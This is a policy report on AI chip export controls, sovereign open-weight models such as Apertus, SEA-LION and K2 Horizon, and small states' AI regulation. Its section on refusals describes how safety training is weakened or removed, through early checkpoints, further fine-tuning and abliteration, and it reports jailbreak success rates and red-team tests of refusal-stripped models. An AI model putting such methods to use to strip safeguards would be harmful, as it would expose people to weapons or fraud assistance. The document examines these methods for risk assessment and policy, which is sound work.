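Critics can object that all this concerns American rivalry with China, and that a country which leaks chips weakens the American lead without making anyone less safe. Much in the American documents supports this objection. Cotton complains that diversion "undermines American AI leadership" and helps China's AI industry. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access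 to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule names some safety concerns, such as weapons of mass destruction, but only when the wrong people have the computing power.

Several details of the rule are better explained by rivalry than by concern for safety. An American company can fill a Malaysian data centre with chips without the new country licence, and can train any model there. The rule also abolished the earlier control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models, which the government had never enforced, although stolen or leaked weights are one of the more obvious dangers. The licence process does not cover how carefully a customer tests its models.

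Export controls might still make people safer, as their defenders would argue. If Chinese laboratories have less computing power, fewer developers work near the frontier, and the leaders have room to slow down when a test goes badly. But this only helps if the leaders do slow down, which the controls do not require.

A better argument is that governments cannot limit dangerous training runs, in China or anywhere else, without knowing where the chips are and who uses them. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would require the records that Malaysia lacks. A Malaysian customer register would serve safety, whatever the American motive for demanding it, provided that it also covered American customers. If it listed only Chinese customers and was shared only with Washington, it would serve only the United States.

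*US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes the region's professed neutrality between Washington and Beijing as part of its appeal. A rule based on a customer's nationality forces host states to take sides, whereas one based on the size of a training run would not. Singapore could more easily ask every tenant to report runs above 10^26 operations than ask only the Chinese ones, and a rule for all tenants would fit better with the Call for Control that its prime minister signed.

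### What would show how much a weak host matters

Nvidia's halt covers four countries at once, so the next few months will test whether a clampdown makes restricted chips scarcer for Chinese laboratories or only sends customers to the Gulf, India or Japan. The halt's effect will be hard to isolate because lawful H200 sales and Huawei's production will change over the same months. The effect on new models should be strongest in early training, where Chinese laboratories rely on Nvidia most, according to TechSpot.

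Licence applications will produce better data, if the US government publishes any of it. Data centres that want to keep their Chinese customers have to declare them by 17 February, which should give Washington its first rough count of the computing power those customers rent. Matching the serial numbers of chips shipped to Malaysia and Singapore since 2023 against the machines now in those countries' data centres would give a similar count for smuggling. Both counts would measure only how much computing power leaked. Judging the harm would also require knowing which models Chinese companies trained on it, what those models can do, and whether the companies could have trained them on the chips they had at home.

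## Whether sovereign models spread danger or lower standards

When a government publishes a model's weights, it helps anyone with a computer able to run the model, whereas a smuggled server helps one laboratory. Developers in the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland and Singapore all published new models between July and September 2026. Such models might give criminals and terrorists abilities they would otherwise lack. Governments eager to own a model might also test it less carefully than private companies do, which would make careless releases look normal.

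### The models and where they came from

A model's size is the number of its parameters, or weights. Developers train it on text cut into tokens, each about as long as a short word, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The larger model in Switzerland's Apertus family has 70 billion parameters and has trained on 17 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations

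This is about a fourteenth of California's threshold for frontier models and a little below 10^25, the level above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risks. The other estimates here use the same rule, except the one for SEA-LION, which is based on the number of chips and hours.

| Model, with public weights | Parameters | Starting point | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
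| Falcon 180B (Emirates, 2023) | 180 billion | From scratch | About 4 × 10^24 |
| K2 Horizon (Emirates, September 2026) | 0.9 to 375 billion | From scratch | Almost certainly below 10^26 |
| Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland, July 2026) | 8 and 70 billion | The developers' own 2025 model | About 7 × 10^24 for the larger |
| SEA-LION v4.8 (Singapore, September 2026) | 30 and 120 billion | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 | At most 5 × 10^22, on top of Nvidia's |

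The Emirates have two model families. One is Falcon, made by the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body in Abu Dhabi. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) notes that Falcon 180B was the largest openly available model until Meta overtook it. TII has since worked on a smaller scale. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) reports that it was training on about 256 H100 chips by late 2024, and its Falcon-H1R, released in January 2026, has 7 billion parameters.

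MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, makes the K2 family of models. It built K2 Think, released in September 2025, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba (*K2-Think* (2025)). The university presented the successor, MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), as its first fully sovereign reasoning model. K2 Horizon followed in September 2026, and MBZUAI (2026) published its code and training data as well as its weights. Three of the six K2 Horizon models copy the layer dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen3, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), but they inherit none of Qwen's behaviour because the developers trained their own weights. The largest uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token, so its training would have needed about 725 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than forty times as many as Apertus was trained on.

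Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus. Its developers say they are not trying to compete with private companies' frontier models (CSCS, 2026).

Singapore has moved from building its own models to adapting existing ones. AI Singapore, a national programme, trained the first SEA-LION model from scratch in 2023 as part of a project with a budget of about 52 million dollars, Chavez reports. Later versions started from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and version 4 partly from Qwen (*OpenSeal* (2026)). AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) gives chip counts and times for the latest version that add up to about 13,000 chip-hours in total for both sizes, compared with roughly 2 million for the Apertus update.

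### How refusals pass from one model to another

A language model first learns to continue text, and developers train it to refuse dangerous requests only later, in a much shorter phase. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each version of a model refused a set of requests that look dangerous but are mostly harmless. The 70-billion-parameter model refused 2.9 percent after its first round of instruction training and 67.6 percent after its last. The model from each stage is public, so anyone who wants a version that seldom refuses can download an early one.

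Further training can also weaken refusals by accident. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 further on an ordinary set of instructions, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.3 percent to about 16 percent. Refusals are even easier to remove on purpose. In a method called abliteration, someone finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights so the model can no longer produce it.

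SEA-LION can inherit Nvidia's refusals in two ways. After training Nvidia's models further on South-East Asian data, AI Singapore used Nvidia's largest Nemotron 3 model as a teacher, which scored each answer token by token so that SEA-LION learned to answer as the teacher would. AI Singapore then merged the result with one of Nvidia's finished models, combining the two sets of weights into one.

The developers compared the result with Nvidia's own models on a test of whether a model recognises unsafe or culturally inappropriate text. They ran each test eight times. A score of zero is about what random guessing would achieve.

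| Language | Nvidia, 30 billion | SEA-LION, 30 billion | Nvidia, 120 billion | SEA-LION, 120 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 36.2 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 55.0 | 46.1 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 28.8 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 14.1 | 45.8 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 36.6 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

Adaptation helped more often than it hurt, but it lowered the Indonesian score at both sizes, and Indonesia has by far the region's largest population. The most worrying result is for Tamil in the smaller model, whose score for understanding the language rose from 23.5 to 75.3 while its score for recognizing whether a request is safe stayed at zero. The safety test measures only this recognition, not how often SEA-LION would carry out a harmful request.

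A model can pick up habits from its training data even when its developer builds it from scratch. Apertus sometimes says that another company made it, although Xu and colleagues found nothing in its later training data that would explain this. They suspect it picked up the habit from text written by other AI models. Chavez describes a Taiwanese model that gave China's National Day when asked for the date of National Day, probably in part because of Chinese training data.

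Apertus refuses nearly all plain harmful requests but is much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 1.3 percent of direct requests and 31.5 percent of jailbreaks. Its overall rate was 26.5 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters and 39.2 percent for Meta's Llama 3.3. Outsiders have also bypassed the safeguards of at least one other sovereign model soon after its release.

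### What a dangerous user would gain

Marginal risk is the harm that a new model makes possible beyond what people could already do with other models. Let a stand for how much a model helps with one particular harmful task once someone has removed its refusals. For that task, the new model adds roughly

max(a_new − a_best, 0)

where a_best is the figure for the best model that anyone can already download. A weaker model therefore adds nothing, and refusals drop out of the calculation, so Apertus's weakness against jailbreaks matters to ordinary users and to the ministries that deploy it, but hardly at all to a determined terrorist.

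The strongest models with public weights are mostly Chinese, and Apertus is far behind them. Even a small Chinese model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, nearly equals the 70-billion-parameter Apertus at calling software tools (69.1 against 70.1 percent) and is far better at finding and combining information in inputs of 128,000 tokens (94.1 against 65.9 percent).

The comparison is closer for dangerous knowledge. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that would help someone make weapons or attack computers, the larger Apertus got 56.7 percent right and the small Qwen model got 45.8 percent. But Llama 3.3, which Meta published in December 2024 and which has as many parameters as the larger Apertus, got 57.1 percent. On this measure, the Swiss release gave attackers no more dangerous knowledge than they could have had 19 months earlier.

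The Swiss Apertus team removed the refusals from each release candidate and gave these versions to outside evaluators. Those with early access included Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, and two federal bodies, the Cyber-Defence Campus and Spiez Laboratory, which specialises in nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The modified models wrote realistic-looking weapon recipes, but the team found none that would be enough to build a weapon at home or that went beyond what is on the web. Orange Cyberdefense judged Apertus significantly less useful for hacking than other common open-weight models.

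These tests support the view that Apertus adds almost no risk, though they have gaps. The team assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home. It therefore left out biological and nuclear weapons, the danger that worries specialists most, as too hard for such a person. It also kept its test criteria private, because they could help an attacker, and it summarises the outside evaluators' findings itself. Xu and colleagues say the main protection against misuse is the model's limited ability rather than its training to refuse. This protection will weaken as the models improve.

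A sovereign model is more likely to add risk in a language that other models handle badly. The larger SEA-LION raised the overall score in Burmese from 5.0 to 31.4 and in Tamil from 21.8 to 56.4. That should help speakers of these languages, but it could equally help someone trying to defraud them. AI Singapore's comparison covers only Nvidia's models, so a Chinese or Google model may already be as good in these languages. Fraud in a neglected language is a real harm, but it is mostly local and very different from a novice making a virus.

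K2 Horizon is the sovereign model most likely to matter worldwide. MBZUAI says it built the 375-billion-parameter version to compete with the leading open-weight models at reasoning and at carrying out tasks by itself. If it only equals them, it adds little danger. A sovereign model would add more if it became the best downloadable model at a task with severe consequences, such as guiding someone with basic laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen, or breaking into a defended network on its own.

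This could happen in two ways. A country could overtake the Chinese developers, which would probably take far more computing power than these projects have used. The Apertus runs reached at most about 300 trillion operations a second per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips of the Alps supercomputer, nearly the whole machine, would need more than a year to reach 10^26 operations, and the Apertus team has to share it with other scientists. The Emirates are better placed, because the chips that the United States has allowed G42 to buy could do the same work in weeks. Alternatively, Chinese companies could stop publishing their weights. Their old models would stay in circulation, and the first sovereign model to surpass the last of them would become the main concern.

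### What the Emirati developers promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, two Emirati developers, G42 and TII, joined the companies that promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. G42 published its framework that month. It sets thresholds for a model's ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and lists the protections a model must have once it crosses them. METR's count of companies that had published frameworks by the end of 2025 did not include TII. One of the two Emirati signatories kept the promise, about the same proportion as in the whole group.

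The larger problem is that the Emirates' most capable public model comes from MBZUAI, which promised nothing in Seoul. G42 joined MBZUAI in announcing K2 Think V2 (MBZUAI, 2026), but it is unclear whether G42's framework applies to a model built by the university. When MBZUAI launched K2 Horizon, it described results in mathematics, reasoning, coding and agentic tasks. Hector Liu, who directs the institute's Silicon Valley laboratory, said developers could "verify every claim we make along the way", but the announcement made no claims about safety and did not mention safety testing. MBZUAI may have tested the models without saying so. Even so, a developer that publishes a 375-billion-parameter model with its full recipe should tell the public what it checked before release, as the Swiss did for a much smaller model.

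AI Singapore and the Swiss universities did not sign in Seoul either, so they broke no promise. AI Singapore's report on SEA-LION covers one type of safety test and does not address whether the model could help with weapons or hacking. Presumably it relies on Nvidia for that, which is reasonable as long as the adaptation changes little, but nobody has to check whether it does. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, for example, a company that modifies a model normally takes over the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. SEA-LION v4.8 used a tiny fraction of what Nvidia did, but the Tamil results show that such a small addition can change a lot.

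A government that backs a model may also favor weaker regulation. In 2023 the French and German governments supported the financing of Mistral and Aleph Alpha, their countries' best-known AI developers. Chavez recounts that late that year, in the debate on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that regulation that held back innovation could harm a country's chances in AI. This is the best evidence that owning or backing a model can lower standards, though all three countries are large and the EU adopted binding rules for such models anyway. The Emirates have a stronger conflict of interest because the state both funds the developers and writes the rules.

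Governments rarely build sovereign models for safety reasons. According to Stanford, foreign reaction to Washington's withdrawal of Fable 5 focused more on the American "kill switch" than on what the model could do. That reaction will probably lead to more sovereign models, built by governments that give little thought to testing them.

### The case for open public models

Supporters of Apertus reply that a public model can show what good practice looks like. Martin Jaggi, one of its leaders, called the first version "a blueprint" for trustworthy and sovereign AI (EPFL's *Apertus*). The team has published its training data, code, intermediate versions and the charter of values behind the model's behaviour. It also voluntarily published a document on transparency and copyright under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside assessment from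 Dublin, scored the public summary of the training data at 87 out of 100 for transparency, but gave its general information section only 48 for clarity.

This openness lets researchers study every intermediate version of a model to find out when in training an unsafe behaviour appeared, and perhaps which data caused it, which a closed model does not allow. Apertus researchers have already built a detector that reads the model's internal activity to spot invented facts, after they found out why the method had failed at first. The findings may not carry over to models that cost thousands of times more, but methods of measurement often do.

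Developing a public model also gives a country practice in evaluating models, and Switzerland, with nine million people, gains more from a few experienced evaluators than from a slightly better chatbot. Before Apertus, few Swiss federal laboratories had reason to examine a language model with its refusals removed. Spiez Laboratory and the Cyber-Defence Campus have now done so, and they could use the same skill to examine a foreign model before a hospital or ministry used it. An EPFL laboratory has also worked with the UN's computing centre on a shared way to evaluate the safety of language models, according to a notice published alongside Rietz-Pankoke, Russo and Anchisi's *Apertus 1.5*.

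Building a model to train evaluators would be expensive, however. They could learn most of the same skills on Chinese or American models with public weights, using a small part of the 9 million chip-hours the project received. But they would not know what data those models were trained on, and that knowledge helps explain why a model fails a test.

Chavez argues that a country with its own model gains a seat in international AI governance, because it has expertise and a direct stake in the rules. So far there is little evidence for this. Switzerland has the best-documented public model of any small state, but it was not among the countries that launched the Call for Control in September. Iceland and Moldova, which have no comparable model, signed it. Singapore's influence comes more from its diplomats and from meetings such as the one that produced the Singapore Consensus than from SEA-LION.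 Expertise may matter more when governments start to negotiate the details of testing, because a delegate who has seen a model fail can argue about how to test it.

If Apertus raises other developers' standards, it will most likely do so through buyers. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents, and the Basel news site Bajour chose it because its journalists know what they are building on. If public authorities asked every supplier for the kind of documentation that comes with Apertus, commercial developers would have to provide it or lose the contract. For now, suppliers can ignore the Swiss example because most customers want the most capable model, and Apertus is well behind the leading ones.

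### What evidence would settle it

One evaluator could remove the refusals from the largest versions of K2 Horizon, SEA-LION and Apertus and from the strongest Chinese model with public weights, then give each the same tasks in biology and hacking. If a sovereign model did clearly better than the others on any task, the claim about proliferation would be right for that model. The evaluator should repeat the fraud and persuasion tasks in Burmese, Tamil and Indonesian, where the gap between models may be widest. The UK AI Security Institute could do this without anyone's permission because the weights are public.

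Reports of real misuse would also test this claim. Security companies and police sometimes identify the model behind a fraud or an intrusion. If criminals almost always use Chinese or American models, the sovereign ones add little danger. A series of cases in Myanmar in which criminals used SEA-LION would be evidence against the claim, provided that they had a reason to prefer that model.

The Emirates could answer the critics by publishing a framework for TII and safety results for K2 Horizon before their next large releases. If another model of that size appears without either, it will be hard to argue that the Emirati developers take the Seoul promises seriously. The Swiss will soon face a harder test, because Apertus 2 is due within months, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). If it is much more capable, the team can no longer leave out biological weapons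 because the model is only medium-sized. It remains to be seen whether the Swiss would withhold the weights if Spiez Laboratory found something serious. No developer of a sovereign model has yet had to make that choice publicly.

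## Whether weak national rules draw AI developers

Switzerland has not passed an AI law, so if Spiez Laboratory found a serious problem in the next Apertus model, no such law would oblige the developers to withhold it. A company that disliked safety rules elsewhere might choose to train or release its models in such a country. Other governments might then weaken their own rules, or never write any, for fear of losing developers.

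### What a move would require

Moving a laboratory is much harder than registering a company in a tax haven, so a developer would do it only if complying with safety rules cost more. Two other things would also have to be true:

- The rules must depend on where the company is. The EU AI Act binds any company that puts a model on the European market, so a developer that moved from Paris to Singapore would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers.
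- The old country must let the company go. Washington used export control law in June 2026 to decide who could use Anthropic's models, and it could presumably try something similar if an American laboratory wanted to leave.

Governments can weaken their rules merely because ministers believe a company might leave, even if the company does not intend to.

### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU later passed the Act with duties for makers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI signed the code of practice that explains how to meet them.

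California offers better evidence that threats to leave work. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed it and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so leaving would not help. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but requires neither audits nor a shutdown mechanism. Newsom gave other reasons for the veto, chiefly that the bill regulated models by size, regardless of how people used them, but the rule did get weaker after OpenAI's warning. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco under SB 53.

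The best-known AI company to move to a small state is probably Manus, which makes AI agents and moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Most accounts attribute the move to American limits on Chinese AI companies' access to investment and chips. Manus built its agent on other companies' models, so it was not a frontier developer. But a frontier developer could move a single training run without moving its offices, and outsiders would rarely learn why it chose the site.

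The rules that European governments have relaxed are mostly about how people use AI. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Deasey-Weinstein recounts in *When the framework doesn't fit*. Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) had already blamed lobbying by industry and member states for slowing the Act. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes European leaders who wanted a pause because they feared that the United States would race ahead. The duties were also delayed because many member states had missed the deadline for appointing authorities and the guidance that companies needed was late. The duties for makers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, stayed in place.

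Competition with the United States probably weakened European rules, but there is little sign that anyone in Brussels worried about losing developers to Singapore or Switzerland.

Critics of the EU's AI Act think it drives development away. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* counts 40 large foundation models from American companies in one year, 15 from China and three from the EU, and argues that the Act will widen the gap. But the gap opened before the Act's duties on model makers applied. The prospect of these duties may have deterred some investors, but European developers also had far less money and computing power.

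### What twenty jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues studied what governments without a frontier developer require of general-purpose AI, covering 19 countries and the EU. In June and July 2026, five researchers read the original laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. An AI model helped find and classify passages, which a researcher then checked. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, test models and report serious incidents, and for prohibitions with some means of detecting breaches. Where a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result. An outside expert reviewed the findings for each country.

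Of the 382 relevant provisions in the 101 documents, only 85 (22 percent) are binding law in force. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none.

National rules are most clearly weak on testing. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, 90 let organisations assess themselves and only six are binding. Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. In their detailed findings, however, they count an article of South Korea's 2025 AI law as applying to companies that build models, which makes South Korea a borderline case. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

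None of the four smallest jurisdictions in the sample obliges a developer to test a model.

| State | Binding provisions | What it recommends or expects | Reporting of serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A few, mostly for single sectors | Developers use its published testing methods | Recommended above a threshold that nobody has set |
| Israel | None | Financial firms watch for fraud that uses generative AI | Expected of financial firms and users of AI, not developers |
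| Switzerland | None | One document with prohibitions | None |
| United Arab Emirates | Two, in the data rules of a Dubai financial zone | Ethics principles; yearly outside security reviews of banks' AI suppliers | None |

Singapore is the most active of the four, with 13 documents. Its testing toolkit, AI Verify, is one of the few government toolkits that name specific attacks to try on a model. The government has also committed to testing frontier models itself. However, a developer could ignore all of this without breaking any rule on testing.

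The Emirates account for nearly three-quarters of the sample's prohibitions on loss of control, such as a principle that AI should not hurt or deceive people autonomously, but almost all of these prohibitions are advisory. In June 2026 the country set up a federal AI authority with enforcement powers, which few countries have, but the authority had almost no binding AI rules to enforce. MBZUAI could therefore release K2 Horizon that September without having to show the authority any test results.

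An expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted attributed Switzerland's near-absence of AI rules to reliance on the EU AI Act, which Swiss companies have to follow anyway if they sell in the EU. Relying on the Act saves Switzerland the work of writing its own law, but it is an odd way to attract developers who want to avoid European rules.

The survey's only direct evidence that governments regulate AI lightly to help their industry is a Canadian expert's view that Canada prefers sector-by-sector rules because it wants to commercialise AI. The pattern across countries is also suggestive. Outside the EU, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted the most demanding duties for developers, while countries with larger AI industries tend to prefer voluntary ones. None of the four bills has passed, and Schwab and colleagues leave open whether industry and light rules are connected.

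Written law can also understate how much power a government has over companies in practice. The sample includes no binding rules from Japan, but a Japanese expert said that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the Emirates that ignored the central bank's guidance would risk its licence. However, neither government has that kind of power over a developer in California.

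The sample deliberately excludes every country with a frontier developer, so it cannot show whether light rules attract such developers. Half of the jurisdictions in the sample have no binding rules, but the leading American developers have remained in a state that has them.

### One model or many

Weak national rules matter less if a strict rule elsewhere shapes the model that everyone uses. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected this to happen with EU rules, particularly at large American companies whose systems the EU AI Act would class as high-risk. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* predicted a much smaller effect. The debate has since narrowed to exactly what a company has to change.

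Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides. According to J. Christoph, European privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and it then made no sense to keep a worse system for other countries. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents, giving European customers the full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum. Training the model is the expensive part and is already done, so preparing two sets of documents costs little.

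M. V. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code will in effect follow it worldwide. Christoph partly agrees, accepting that rules for the most capable models might eventually force changes to the model, but only if the EU specifies them early enough. Otherwise, companies guess at the rules and build their own compliance systems, which are expensive to unify later.

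Both arguments depend on the same comparison. A company follows a European rule everywhere if

D > S

where D is the cost of keeping a separate European version and S is the cost of following the rule outside Europe. Suppose a second set of documents costs 1 million dollars, and publishing the full set worldwide would reveal secrets worth 20 million. The company will keep two sets. Now suppose the rule requires it to remove dangerous biology texts from the training data. A second training run might cost 1 billion dollars, while a slightly less useful model loses 50 million in sales outside Europe, so the company will train one model and sell it everywhere. The figures are invented, but real ones would probably have to be very different to reverse either result.

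Many safety measures fall between these cases. Refusal training comes late in development and costs fairly little, so developers could make a stricter European version without starting again. They can also turn output filters on or off by country. But a company would need to test each version separately, which raises D. Tests for dangerous abilities favour Iradukunda's side, because a company that discovers its model can help make a virus knows this about the model it sells in every country.

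A company can also keep a model out of the EU. Meta's licence for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 families barred people and companies based in the EU from using them. Meta also refused to sign the code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta must still obey the Act for any model it offers in the EU, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains, but it can show compliance in its own way.

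Few other governments have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru, which has two AI laws but, according to analysts, little capacity to enforce them. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, finds that the Act's influence abroad is better described as "experimentalist" governance, in which governments try different approaches to a shared problem and learn from each other.

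The spread of company practices matters more to a small state than the copying of laws because it requires no regulator at home. To make more use of it, Iradukunda suggests that a government could record serious incidents using the EU code's categories of harm and report them to the AI Office, which can demand information from a developer, test the model and order its withdrawal from the European market. A small country would then benefit from powers it could never exercise alone, though Iradukunda warns that the better-resourced partner in such arrangements tends to set the agenda.

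### Ireland as Europe's regulator

Under the "one-stop shop" in the GDPR, the European privacy law, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cases that cross borders. Many of the largest companies, including Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft, have headquarters in Ireland, partly because of its low corporate tax. The Irish Data Protection Commission, in a country of 5 million, therefore investigates these companies on behalf of some 450 million people. It must send its draft decisions to the other national authorities concerned. If they object and no compromise follows, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, decides.

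Critics have long suspected Ireland of protecting the technology companies based there. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) reported in 2023 that other regulators had overruled three-quarters of the Irish Data Protection Commission's decisions in major European cases since 2018. According to The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023), the commission closed 83 percent of cross-border complaints by "amicable resolution", a settlement without a penalty, and the ICCL called Ireland "the bottleneck of enforcement". In Ekō's *Ireland's data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta*, a campaigner accuses the commission of behaving like "Meta's assistant".

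The commission's supporters answer its critics mainly by pointing to the size of its fines. Irish Legal News' *Ireland at centre of GDPR enforcement in Europe* puts the Irish total at 4.04 billion euros, including the largest privacy fine in EU history, 1.2 billion euros against Meta in 2023. In April 2025 the commission fined TikTok 530 million euros over transfers of Europeans' data to China. Supporters also say that settlements get people an answer faster than an investigation would. New cases rose 45 percent to 16,160 in 2025, which slowed the commission's responses, according to Mondaq's *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025*.

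The fines are weaker evidence of strict Irish enforcement than they seem. William Fry's *A Record Breaking Year* shows that the TikTok decision made up almost all of the 2025 total. The Irish commission's draft decision on Meta's data transfers included no fine, and the other regulators insisted on one. On this evidence, the critics are right that Ireland was often too lenient, but the system worked better than they feared because other regulators could correct Ireland's decisions, much as port inspectors did with ships flying flags of convenience.

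Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also affected how American companies train AI. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts at the commission's request, and resumed the next year with changes. That August the commission took X to the Irish High Court over its use of posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data. These cases concerned privacy, and a model trained on fewer European posts is not noticeably safer. But they show that a small country's regulator can change a training plan within weeks when it has legal authority and a large market behind it.

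The EU AI Act gives Ireland a smaller role. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so a developer cannot choose a lenient national regulator for its model by opening an office in Dublin. Under the 2026 amendments, some companies also report serious incidents directly to the AI Office. Ireland mainly polices AI systems on its own market, and in September 2025 it named 15 existing authorities to do so. This arrangement removes the weak link that critics saw in privacy enforcement. But unlike in privacy enforcement, no board of national regulators can overrule the AI Office if it is slow or timid, and Iradukunda considers the office under-resourced for its task.

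### Countries without a regulator

In much of the world, AI rules are light because governments are short of people and money. In workshops and visits across eleven countries and territories, the UN Development Programme found that many of the most consequential decisions about AI happen in procurement offices, supplier contracts and software updates, where civil servants often have no clear guidance or approval process (*Small States, Big Signals*, 2026). In Trinidad and Tobago, several institutions share oversight of AI and have to coordinate with few resources.

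Shareef, a former Maldives technology minister, writes in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that data protection authorities in small island states have one to five technical staff, and that a small state buying a national identity system may find only two credible suppliers. The Cayman Islands, with 89,000 people, has no dedicated AI regulator and plans to train its financial regulator and ombudsman to handle AI, according to Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the territory's AI strategy.

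A regulator with three employees gives developers little reason to move to a country. The greater danger is that such a government buys a system it cannot check. People in Trinidad and Tobago told UNDP that procurement could help, because a ministry can put safety conditions into a contract without waiting for parliament to pass a law. Shareef is more pessimistic, since a small state's contract is "a rounding error" to a global supplier, which can refuse the conditions and lose almost nothing.

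Shareef proposes that neighbouring states act together through bodies such as the Caribbean Community and the Pacific Islands Forum, sharing technical staff and bargaining jointly. Suppliers would have to list their training-data sources and subcontractors, and give notice before changing a model in a way that affects who qualifies for a public service. These conditions would do little about loss of control in an American laboratory, but a ministry would at least learn when the system it relies on has changed, which few of these governments could find out on their own.
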